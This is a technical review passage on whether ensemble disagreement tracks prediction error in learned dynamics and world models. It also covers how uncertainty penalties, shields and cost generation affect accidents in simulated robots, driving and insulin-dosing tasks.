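In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles with other methods for classifying images, news texts and responses to online advertisements. They used increasingly distorted test data, such as images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates on most measures, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. But every method's estimates became less reliable as the distortion grew, and methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test data were usually not well calibrated on distorted data. These tests changed the inputs but not the correct answers, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

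Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles of dynamics models on recorded movements of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and tested them on recordings of other policies. Their best uncertainty measure, which combines disagreement with the members' predicted noise, had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.79 with the true error. Disagreement alone, measured as the largest gap between any two members' predictions, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.77.

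They then trained policies inside the model without an uncertainty penalty and kept those whose performance the model overestimated most. On the states these policies reached, the correlation for the combined measure fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah and stayed at 0.79 for Hopper. The measure was therefore less reliable for HalfCheetah where a policy had exploited the model's errors.

The combined measure also detected sudden large errors. When one of the largest 1% of errors was compared with another prediction, the measure ranked the large error higher 93% of the time. But its average precision was 0.25, so across the possible alarm thresholds only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. That is 25 times better than random alarms but would still interrupt a robot often.

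Lu and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement followed prediction error more closely than it followed distance from the training data. This is an advantage because a model can predict accurately in states far from its training data, and a filter that blocked all such states would be needlessly restrictive. The laws of motion stayed the same in all of these tests.

### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

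Khan and Šiljak changed the laws of motion in their experiment. They trained three copies of DINO-WM's predictor for the block-pushing task Push-T. The copies shared a pretrained vision network that stayed fixed during training. Each copy received the last three camera frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action. A separate small network converted latent states into block positions so the researchers could measure errors in physical units.

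They ran each of 200 simulations twice, with the same starting state and actions, and changed something partway through one of the two runs. The table gives the ratio of the changed run to the unchanged run for predictions one step ahead.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block slides on | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
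| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no physical effect | × 1.13 |

The largest rise in disagreement came from the one change that had no physical effect. On the slippery floor, the observed prediction error doubled, but an alarm threshold that flagged 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the runs there. Disagreement could not rise at the moment of the shove, because the input frames did not yet show it. Two steps later, the frames showed the shove, but disagreement had dropped to 0.74 of its normal level.

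A planner that runs a long rollout from a single frame is even less likely to get a warning. A change after that frame is not in the inputs, so each ensemble member predicts exactly what it would have predicted without the change.

The fall in disagreement on the slippery floor does not seem to be a measurement error. Correcting for mistakes in the position readings raised the error ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves further, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement still fell by 14% to 45%. Disagreement also fell as friction rose in their tests at several fixed friction levels, but they discarded that result because the block's reduced movement explained most of it.

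Under familiar conditions, ensemble disagreement helped predict the physical error, but less so later in a rollout. The rank correlation between them was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 by step 15. Both figures are for predictions compared at the same step. Pooling all the steps makes the correlation look higher because error and disagreement both grow along a rollout. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranks errors as well as disagreement does.

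### Why the members agreed

Khan and Šiljak tested whether the vision network had lost the information about the floor or the predictors had ignored it. They trained a classifier on the network's features for the same three frames. Given one sequence from each floor, the classifier identified the slippery one 77% of the time, so the features retained some of the information. For the change in contact friction, classification was correct 60% of the time with the features and 88% with the raw images, so the vision network had lost some of that information.

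They then removed the block's motion from the input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, where the block was sliding, this changed the latent prediction error by less than 3% for every model they tested, and DINO-WM's publicly released predictor did slightly better without the motion. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier frames but almost none of the motion between them.

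This leads to the paper's main argument, which is that members cannot disagree about something that none of them represents. Let v be the block's recent motion and c everything else in the input. The disagreement among M members is

D(c, v) = (1/M) Σ |fₘ(c, v) − f̄(c, v)|²

where f̄ is their average prediction. If every member ignores v, then fₘ(c, v) = fₘ(c), and D depends on c alone. A slippery floor changes v and the true next state, so the error can grow to any size while D stays the same.

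The braking car had no measurement of friction, whereas the block-pushing model had information about friction but never learned to use it. Khan and Šiljak suggest that the model didn't need this information during training. Friction never varied in the training data, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix the problem. This is convincing for members that differ only in their random starting parameters, since nothing in their training leads them to use v, but less convincing for members with different training data. If one member had also trained on slippery floors and predicted that a moving block would slide another 5 cm, while the others predicted that it would stop, their disagreement would rise. Khan and Šiljak themselves propose testing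 members with different vision networks.

The argument also doesn't explain why disagreement fell by 23% on the slippery floor. If the members ignore the block's motion, disagreement should have stayed about the same.

The study covers one task and an ensemble of three models, each trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model. Better-trained members would disagree by different amounts, which could change how often the alarm goes off. The result of the motion test is more reliable because the test gave the same result on the released model.

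### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement can also fail when the laws of motion stay the same. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their policies inside rollouts. The researchers trained models on four simulated tasks, one with a pole on a cart and three with legged robots, and repeated each training run five times. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. A decoder turned latent states into body positions, which they compared with the result of the same actions in the simulator.

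For each training run, 50-step rollouts started from the ten states with the least ensemble disagreement and the ten with the most. In the rollouts from low-disagreement states, prediction error grew while disagreement stayed low. In the rollouts from high-disagreement states, disagreement quickly fell to the same low level, even though error kept accumulating.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to predictions drifting towards latent states that are common in the training data. Suppose a running robot stumbles in a way the data did not cover. The model may predict a few odd states and then a normal stride, because it trained mostly on normal strides. Every later prediction then starts from a familiar state, so the ensemble members agree even though the real robot has fallen. In the earlier error bound, disagreement estimates ε, the error that one step adds, but gives little information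 about the accumulated error eₖ.

The rollouts also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the agent did well in most of the familiar states. If accidents are rare in the training data, the same drift could make a model underestimate the harm from unsafe behaviour, although the experiments did not include a measure of harm.

Models that work directly on low-dimensional states, such as joint angles and speeds, tend to fail more visibly. In a HalfCheetah example from Berger and colleagues, an ensemble of such models produced an unstable rollout from an unfamiliar state, and its uncertainty stayed high as the error grew. That high uncertainty would warn a planner, and it fits the good correlations that Lu and colleagues found for such models. However, the comparison rests on selected rollouts in two different simulators, and Berger and colleagues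 describe the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

Disagreement may also have fallen after the unfamiliar starts partly because of how the researchers chose them. They picked the states with the most disagreement, so later states would probably have had less anyway. This cannot explain the rollouts from familiar starts, where error grew but disagreement never rose. A rule that ends a rollout at the first step with high disagreement would catch many of the unfamiliar starts but miss the slow growth of error from familiar ones.

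The drift does not affect every world model. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement in DINO-WM kept rising for 50 steps, even as it became worse at ranking errors.

### The right order and the wrong size

A planner can compare two plans using an uncertainty signal that ranks errors correctly but gets their size wrong, whereas a safety margin in centimetres also requires the right size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured both ranking and size for a published model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 measurements of the body and joints, 50 times per second. Its developers train walking policies in 100-step (two-second) rollouts and subtract the disagreement of five ensemble members from the reward. Singh tested the released model on ten recorded episodes of simulated walking, without introducing any distribution shift.

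Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This figure pools all the steps, so it is not comparable with Khan and Šiljak's 0.56, but disagreement also ranked errors better than step number alone did. Disagreement was a strong guide to which errors were larger, but it greatly understated their size. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, when 68% should have.

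The spread has to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps to reach 68% coverage. For example, a spread of 0.1 degrees in a joint angle after 100 steps should be widened to about 3 degrees. Using the one-step factor throughout would still leave the ranges almost five times too narrow at step 100.

A short calculation shows how the spread can be so much smaller than the error. Suppose each member's prediction equals the truth plus an error b that all members share and an independent error of its own with variance s². On average,

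squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction = b² + s²/M

disagreement = s²(1 − 1/M)

The shared error b does not appear in the disagreement, and adding members does not reduce it. With five members and no shared error, the spread would be about twice the error of the mean. In the released model, the error after a single step was 8.3 times the spread. Nearly all of that error must have been shared by the five members, or noise that none of them could predict.

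The five members share one large recurrent network, the trunk, which processes the recent history. Each member adds only a small output layer, and Singh calculates that 89% of each member's parameters are shared. If the trunk misrepresents the robot's motion, the error affects all five predictions.

The released code suppresses the spread further during rollouts by averaging the five predictions after each step and giving every member that average as its next input. Suppose one member always predicts 1 cm more forward movement per step than another. If the two ran separately, their predicted positions would be 100 cm apart after 100 steps. With the average fed back, they start every step from the same position and their predictions are never more than 1 cm apart.

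Singh let each member continue from its own predictions instead, which raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Training separate networks also helped. On four test trajectories, five fully independent members reached 60% coverage, and members that shared a trunk reached 46%. In a test with 20 trajectories, three independent members reached 48%, and five members with a shared trunk reached 42%. The independent ensembles also had more parameters in total, so independence may not account for the whole gain, and none of them reached 68%.

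Rescaling the spread separately for each number of steps can correct some of the remaining miscalibration. When Singh fitted the scaling factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation was close to the correct 68%. At 100 steps, however, coverage within two standard deviations was only 84% instead of 95%, so errors outside that range were about three times as common as they should have been. These large errors matter most for a safety constraint. The released model may also have trained on these ten episodes. On episodes that Singh's own models had not trained on, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks.

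The model's separate estimate of random noise fails for a simpler reason. During training, the code draws a sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and variance σ², and penalizes the squared distance between the sample and the true value y. The expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is always smallest at σ = 0. Training therefore pushes the noise estimate towards zero however noisy the data are. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the estimate was 22 times too small. A standard likelihood loss, which penalizes a σ that is too small for the observed errors, recovered the correct level. The robot's policy training ignores this noise estimate, but another system that used the same loss could rely on it.

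### Why one-step checks can mislead

Singh also compared two ways of training the dynamics model. In one-step training, the model always predicts from the true previous state. In rollout training, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own outputs, so it can learn to limit the errors its earlier predictions cause. After 368 steps, the one-step version's error was 5.9 times that of the rollout version, and the rollout version was more accurate on all ten episodes when Singh held each out in turn. For predictions one step ahead, the one-step version was slightly more accurate on average, but on only six of the ten episodes.

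A designer who tested both models one step ahead could therefore choose the wrong one. A later study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), gives another example, in which a model with 30% of its weights removed kept 90% of its advantage over predicting no change when tested one step ahead, but only 39% at two seconds. A short period of further training restored the lost advantage. The same study tested two alternatives to disagreement that also need no recorded outcomes. One measures how fast a small difference between two copies of a rollout grows, and the other checks whether predicted joint angles match predicted joint speeds. Both could rank some groups of models by accuracy, but neither worked for detecting errors while a model was running.

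These studies simulate only one robot, walking with one gait on flat ground. They show that ensemble disagreement can misstate the size of the true prediction error even when conditions match those in training. The studies don't establish how well disagreement would rank predictions by error on ice or with a heavy load.

### Familiar behaviour and random actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement still ranks predictions by their error when the inputs change. Five predictors with different random starting parameters shared one fixed vision network and predicted the movements of a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. When the actions were random, it was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080. In a follow-up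 test, the correlation weakened when either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar.

A correlation near zero means that disagreement could not be used to pick out the worst predictions among the random actions. Disagreement may still have been higher on average for random actions than for familiar behaviour, which would be enough to trigger an alarm. Khan and Šiljak measured this average effect for unfamiliar actions in their block-pushing task. By step 10 of a rollout, the error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

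Disagreement correlated better with prediction error in other kinds of world model. Vakalis repeated the ranking test on TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, with three separately trained copies of each and a mixture of more and less familiar situations. The correlation was 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. Disagreement can therefore remain informative across a range that includes unfamiliar inputs, but how informative it is depends heavily on the model.

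One possible correction is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Weighting the two equally improved the correlation by 0.024 in the original group of models, but when Vakalis applied the same formula to the other two groups, the correlation fell by 0.020 and 0.028. These effects are small, but they suggest that designers should retest such a correction on each new model before relying on it.

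The original test measured error in the vision network's features, which may not be the error that matters for safety. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, Vakalis compared the predicted and actual effects of small changes in the robot's actions. The predicted change in features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, but the part that encoded the robot's speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An estimate that tracked the overall feature error perfectly could miss this mistake. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement ranked latent-space errors far better than errors in the block's position.

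### What a more diverse ensemble could fix

In the formula for shared error, diversity helps if it turns part of b into differences between members. Whether it can do that depends on why the members make the same mistake.

Shared components are the easiest cause to remove. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes how several output layers on one fixed image network can learn nearly the same function, even from different starting parameters. It proposes a training objective that rewards the output layers for behaving differently on inputs unlike the training data. Fully separate networks take more computation, and Singh's results suggest that they help but do not solve the problem.

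*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained ensemble members converged to very similar predictions, which left little disagreement to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, and the tenth, which trained badly, had 6.69%. The ensemble's average prediction was accurate, but its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, even with the outlier included.

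Members can also share a bias from the method, for example when the same regularization pushes them all towards overly simple functions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimation, shows this on artificial data with almost no noise. Systematic error was included in the ensemble's noise estimate, so its aleatoric estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate too low. Adding more members of the same kind would not remove the bias, though using different architectures might.

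The problem of shared training data is harder to overcome. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a standard ensemble captures the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which was larger in its experiments than the uncertainty due to the particular sample of data. Both kinds of uncertainty describe how much predictions would vary if training were repeated with data from the same conditions. In the braking example, members trained on resamples of one dry-road log may disagree at an unfamiliar speed but still agree on a slippery road.

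A change that the ensemble members cannot identify from their inputs needs a different remedy. The system could measure friction directly, or it could train on several levels of friction and infer the current level from recent motion, as context-aware models do. Khan and Šiljak expect varied training to fix the friction problem but warn that the next change may involve something else that was constant in the training data, such as the block's weight or gripper wear.

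Making the ensemble more diverse doesn't fix rollout problems either. For models like Singh's, letting each member continue from its own predictions is an easy improvement. Berger and colleagues suspect that the structure of the world model causes the drift towards familiar states, and they doubt that a better uncertainty estimate alone would be enough to fix it.

### Where disagreement does rise with error

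Some ensembles do disagree more when conditions shift. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) used an ensemble to correct gyroscope readings. Disagreement was low under normal conditions and rose as disturbances became stronger, with very little overlap between the normal and disturbed values. The members' aleatoric uncertainty estimates also rose, but their values overlapped much more, so they would have been less useful for detecting the disturbances.

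*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024) tested neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations describing processes such as heat flow. The networks became inaccurate even when the equations' parameters were only slightly outside the training range. Ensembles estimated uncertainty better there than existing alternatives, which the paper attributes mainly to their diverse predictions. It also proposes DiverseNO, a method that needs less computation because it trains a single model to produce diverse predictions. Changing an equation's parameters resembles changing a system's dynamics, but neural operators often receive those parameters as inputs. When they do, every ensemble member receives information about the change, which the block-pushing predictors did not use.

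These successes do not yet establish a general rule. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the relationship between diversity and calibration under changed inputs still needs deeper theory. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that disagreement is measured without explicitly comparing new inputs with the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether it rises in unfamiliar regions.

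Before anyone relies on ensemble disagreement, Khan and Šiljak recommend a simple check of whether the model's inputs reveal the quantity that might change. Their motion test also checks whether the model uses that information. For a car, an engineer could record the same braking manoeuvre on dry and slippery roads and swap the recent speed readings between the two recordings. If the predicted stopping distance barely changes, the model is making little use of the evidence of slip, and its ensemble is unlikely to give a warning on a slippery road.

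## Simulation tests of planners that use model uncertainty to avoid accidents

To prevent accidents using uncertainty estimates, designers usually make the agent avoid states and actions that its model predicts poorly. In simulation, this works well to stop the agent from exploiting its model's errors. Few studies have counted accidents, but their results suggest that the safety benefit depends on whether the states and actions the model predicts poorly are also the dangerous ones.

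### Two ways to penalise uncertainty

The two standard methods date from 2020 and address offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed log of past trials. An agent that trains inside a model learned from that log can exploit the model's errors, and no new data will correct them.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward at every step of a rollout:

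r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real total reward is at least as high as its total penalised reward in the model. Training on the penalised reward therefore raises a lower limit on real performance.

The proof can require a very large λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and u measures error as total variation distance, λ is 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. An error of 0.01 then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, so the penalty depends on the members' noise estimates, not on how much the members disagree. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks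 theoretical guarantees".

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead. It trains four models and measures the largest gap between any two of their predictions. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the rollout moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a penalty at every step. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 100. MOPO's milder penalty allows a policy to pass briefly through an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is high enough. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that a policy's value in the penalised model can exceed its real value by at most an amount that depends on the model's error in the known region.

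Both groups tested their methods on simulated running and walking robots and measured reward. In one of MOPO's tests, a robot had to learn to jump using logged data from running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the log. MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 datasets. When the HALT state was removed, performance on several robots collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. The full method's predicted score never rose far above its real one.

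These results are good evidence that penalising uncertainty limits model exploitation. They are weaker evidence about accidents, which neither group counted. A running robot loses some reward when it falls, so average reward partly reflects accidents, but a policy can earn a high average reward and still have a rare, severe accident. Yu and colleagues write that offline learning needs much more work before anyone uses it where safety is critical.

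Later work has mostly used the same measure of success. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced that method in simulation and found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward but lowered the predicted reward. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, discard rollouts in which ensemble disagreement is high, but reward the agent for exploring places where it is high so that the model can learn about them. They report better performance on several benchmarks, including a driving simulator.

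### A navigation test that counted collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether an uncertainty penalty prevents collisions. A simulated robot crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with beams of light. At every step, a planner compares 50 random ten-step action sequences in a learned dynamics model and chooses the one with the lowest value of

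distance to the goal + λ × risk

plus a small charge for large actions. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and changed only the definition of risk:

- **Disagreement** is the spread among the predictions of three ensemble members.
- **Lidar distance** is the shortest distance to an obstacle along the predicted path, with a higher penalty for a shorter distance.
- **Time to collision** is the number of steps before that distance falls below 0.4 m, with a higher penalty for an earlier collision.
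- **The classifier** is a small network that estimates the probability of a collision, trained on about 50,000 recorded steps.

The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Every version of the planner faced the same 200 layouts.

| Penalty weight λ | Disagreement | Classifier | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
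| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang explains the result by measuring where disagreement occurs. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles, 0.04 in open space and −0.06 near moving obstacles, which the model could predict well once the robot had seen them.

A model's uncertainty about an outcome does not indicate whether the outcome is dangerous. The model can predict with complete confidence that a robot will drive into a wall. Its prediction of the robot's position can also be very uncertain in an empty hall, where every possible position is safe.

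A penalty on disagreement can therefore make a planner choose a more dangerous path. Suppose one path crosses open ground that the training data barely covered. It would end 2.0 m from the goal, with a disagreement of 0.4 and a 2% risk of collision. Another path follows a familiar narrow corridor and would end 2.2 m from the goal, with a disagreement of 0.1 and a 15% risk of collision. Without a penalty, the planner takes the open path. With λ = 1, the open path scores 2.4 and the corridor 2.3, so the planner takes the corridor, which has the lower score.

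### How far the navigation result extends

The evidence that the disagreement penalty failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Collisions rose from 52 to 68 (26% to 34%). If the penalty had no effect, a difference at least this large between two independent sets of 200 episodes would occur about 8% of the time. A paired comparison could be more sensitive because every version faced the same layouts, but Wang's paired test compares disagreement with the classifier. The difference between their collision rates, 34% and 14%, is far too large to be chance.

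The planner's objective also limits the conclusion. With λ = 0, the objective has no term for obstacles, so the planner only tries to reach the goal. The test shows that disagreement is a poor substitute for predicting collisions, but not whether it would help a planner that already predicts and avoids them. In MOPO, by contrast, the agent subtracts the uncertainty from a reward that can already include a penalty for collisions.

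The lidar result still depends on the dynamics model. A robot cannot measure distances from a place it has not reached, so the planner uses the model to predict the robot's future positions and calculates the distance from each one to the obstacles, which it assumes will stay where they are. This works well if the model predicts the robot's own movement accurately. It would fail for the braking car on a slippery road, because the model predicts the wrong stopping point.

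The classifier's success is harder to interpret. Its inputs are the robot's own position, velocity and action, but the obstacles have new random positions in every episode, so it is unclear how the classifier could be almost perfectly accurate. The 26% baseline also doesn't match the collision rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38% that Wang reports elsewhere for four models with the same kind of planner.

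Wang's workshop paper tests an ensemble of three models in one simulated arena, under conditions that resemble those in training. Wang limits the claim to partially observable settings with sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe outcomes, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere. Within those limits, another result supports the main argument. When Wang increased one model's training data from 25 to 400 episodes, its error in predicting movement fell by a factor of 3.4, but the planner's objective did not account for obstacles, and collisions only fell from 16% to 14%.

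### Familiar dangers in new places

An earlier study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), tested whether agents avoid a known danger in an unfamiliar layout. The agents trained in small grids that each contained a goal and one square of lava, and stepping on the lava counted as a catastrophe. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still stepped on lava in new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

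Two simple changes made these catastrophes much less common. In one, the agent averaged the action values estimated by nine separately trained networks, so a single network's mistake was less likely to decide the action. In the other, a classifier trained on past catastrophes blocked any action it classified as dangerous, and the agent tried its next best action. The classifier sometimes blocked actions unnecessarily, and with more than 100 training grids, agents that used it reached the goal less often than ordinary agents.

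Similar ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between mistake and catastrophe makes the game harder. After a bad jump, the agent cannot avoid the lava while in the air and lands in it several steps later, whereas in the grid it touches the lava one step after the wrong action.

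Disagreement between agents still helped predict catastrophes. Five agents each estimated how much reward would follow from the current state. For agents trained on ten levels, using the spread of their estimates as well as the average improved predictions of whether a catastrophe would occur in the next step. The improvement was smaller over ten steps and for agents trained on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such a signal to call a human for help. But one step before the agent hits the lava, it has already made the fatal jump, so the signal was most informative when it was too late to act on it.

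These ensembles estimated the value of actions and states rather than predicting next states, so the study is only indirect evidence about dynamics models. The new levels also changed the layout but not the rules of movement. Later studies, including Wang's, have tested learned dynamics models directly, and one also changed the dynamics.

### New patients with different dynamics

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which is dangerous when very low or very high. The same dose affects people differently because of bodily traits the agent cannot observe, so the dynamics change when the agent treats a new patient.

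The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximise reward while keeping a separate penalty below a limit. Each agent was trained on a single patient from its age group and then tested on new patients. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the algorithms, time in range was 83–89% on the training patients and 74–78% on the new ones, an average drop of about 10 percentage points. A clinical risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6, although training had aimed to keep it below 5. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups.

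Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a safety filter that checks several of the agent's preferred actions with a learned dynamics model. The model fits a weighted mixture of learned patterns of glucose change to each patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining. If it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL after an action, the shield makes that action less likely. The clinical limit is 70, which leaves a margin of 10 for prediction error. The shield also discourages actions that would raise glucose too far.

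The table shows the change in time in range, in percentage points, for the eight algorithms. The last column shows the number of algorithms under which glucose levels fluctuated more with the shield than without it.

| Simulated patients | Average change | Smallest | Largest | More fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 | −0.2 | +8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2 with an insulin pump | +7.8 | +2.0 | +14.2 | 2 of 8 |
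| Type 2 without a pump | +4.4 | +0.7 | +11.8 | 3 of 8 |

For the seven algorithms that had worked in training, the shield recovered about 6 points on average, a bit more than half of the loss. This is evidence that a learned model can improve safety under changed dynamics if recent data reveal the change. The shield could do little for the worst algorithm, because it only reweights the actions the agent proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse because it gave large corrective doses, which caused low glucose and led to extra meals.

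Near dangerously low blood glucose levels, between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the predictive part of the shield switches off because small model errors had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. In this range, the system relies on the agent's own policy. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, regardless of the model's predictions.

The shield uses no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which Kwon and colleagues leave to future work. It helps because it predicts the harmful event itself with a model that adapts. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the model's forecasts wrong. All of the results come from a simulator.

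### Learning what is unsafe from few violations

A system usually needs examples of a harmful event to predict it, but a well-run operation produces few. If an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the log contains no collisions, and its most dangerous moments are labeled "safe", including some when the robot could no longer have stopped in time by itself.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a learned dynamics model to generate the missing examples. Their method, PROCO, starts with a written description of the safety constraint. A language model, instructed to be stricter than the description, turns it into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The researchers check the program against up to 100 recorded unsafe states and ask for a new version if it misses any or labels too much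 of the safe log as unsafe.

PROCO then runs short rollouts from logged states in an ensemble of dynamics models, keeps the rollouts that reach an unsafe state, and learns from them which states lead to violations. When the ensemble members disagree about the next state, PROCO uses the most dangerous prediction. Disagreement therefore makes it more cautious only if at least one member predicts harm. In an empty hall, for example, every member could predict a different position without making the agent avoid the hall.

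The researchers tested PROCO on 17 simulated navigation and running tasks, using logs from which they had removed every violation. They combined it with three existing algorithms and counted a policy as safe if its scaled cost was at most 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
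| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The policies were much safer but lost half or more of their reward, so part of the safety gain may come from doing less. The dynamics model also contributed, because safety became much worse when the researchers removed it and only relabelled the log. Longer rollouts reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, but had little effect in the running tasks. This is consistent with error growing along a rollout. It also explains why the strict labels help, since they bring the boundary of the unsafe region close enough for a short rollout to reach.

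One of PROCO's proofs assumes that the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions. A change in the dynamics could violate this assumption, but the tests kept the dynamics fixed.

### When a penalty prevents accidents and when it moves them

Uncertainty seems more useful for safety when a designer adds it to a prediction of harm. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train robots in many copies of a physics simulator with different values for properties such as friction. At each step they use

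c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a)

where c is the simulated safety cost and v the disagreement among the simulators about the next state. They prove that a policy that keeps the total of c̃ within its budget also keeps the real cost within it, provided λ is large enough and the real dynamics are close enough to the simulated ones. In their tests the method met its constraints on two real robots without further training. Ordinary training in varied simulators often violated them.

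If friction varies among the simulators, they disagree about hard braking, unlike the dry-road ensemble.

The effect of the penalty depends on which options the agent has. Suppose half of the simulators have a friction coefficient of 0.8 and half have 0.3, and a car travelling at 20 m/s is 150 m from an obstacle. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² stops the car within 100 m on either road, so the simulators make the same prediction. If the car waits and then brakes hard, their predictions differ. The penalty therefore favours gentle braking, which is also the safer choice.

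Now suppose the obstacle is only 40 m ahead. With gentle braking, every simulator predicts a crash at 15.5 m/s. With full braking, the car stops in time on the dry road and crashes at 12.8 m/s on the slippery one. Full braking is better on both roads, but its predicted outcome varies between simulators, so a planner that only avoids such variation would brake gently and be certain to crash. If a crash counts as 1 unit of harm, gentle braking scores 1 and full braking scores 0.5 plus the penalty for variation. A planner that also counts predicted harm therefore brakes fully as long as the penalty is below 0.5.

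An uncertainty penalty therefore reduces accidents when the agent has a predictable option that is also safe, such as slowing down early. It shifts accidents to other situations when the predictable options are the dangerous ones, as in a familiar corridor or an emergency that calls for an unusual manoeuvre. It has no effect on accidents for which the model's predictions agree with one another but are wrong.

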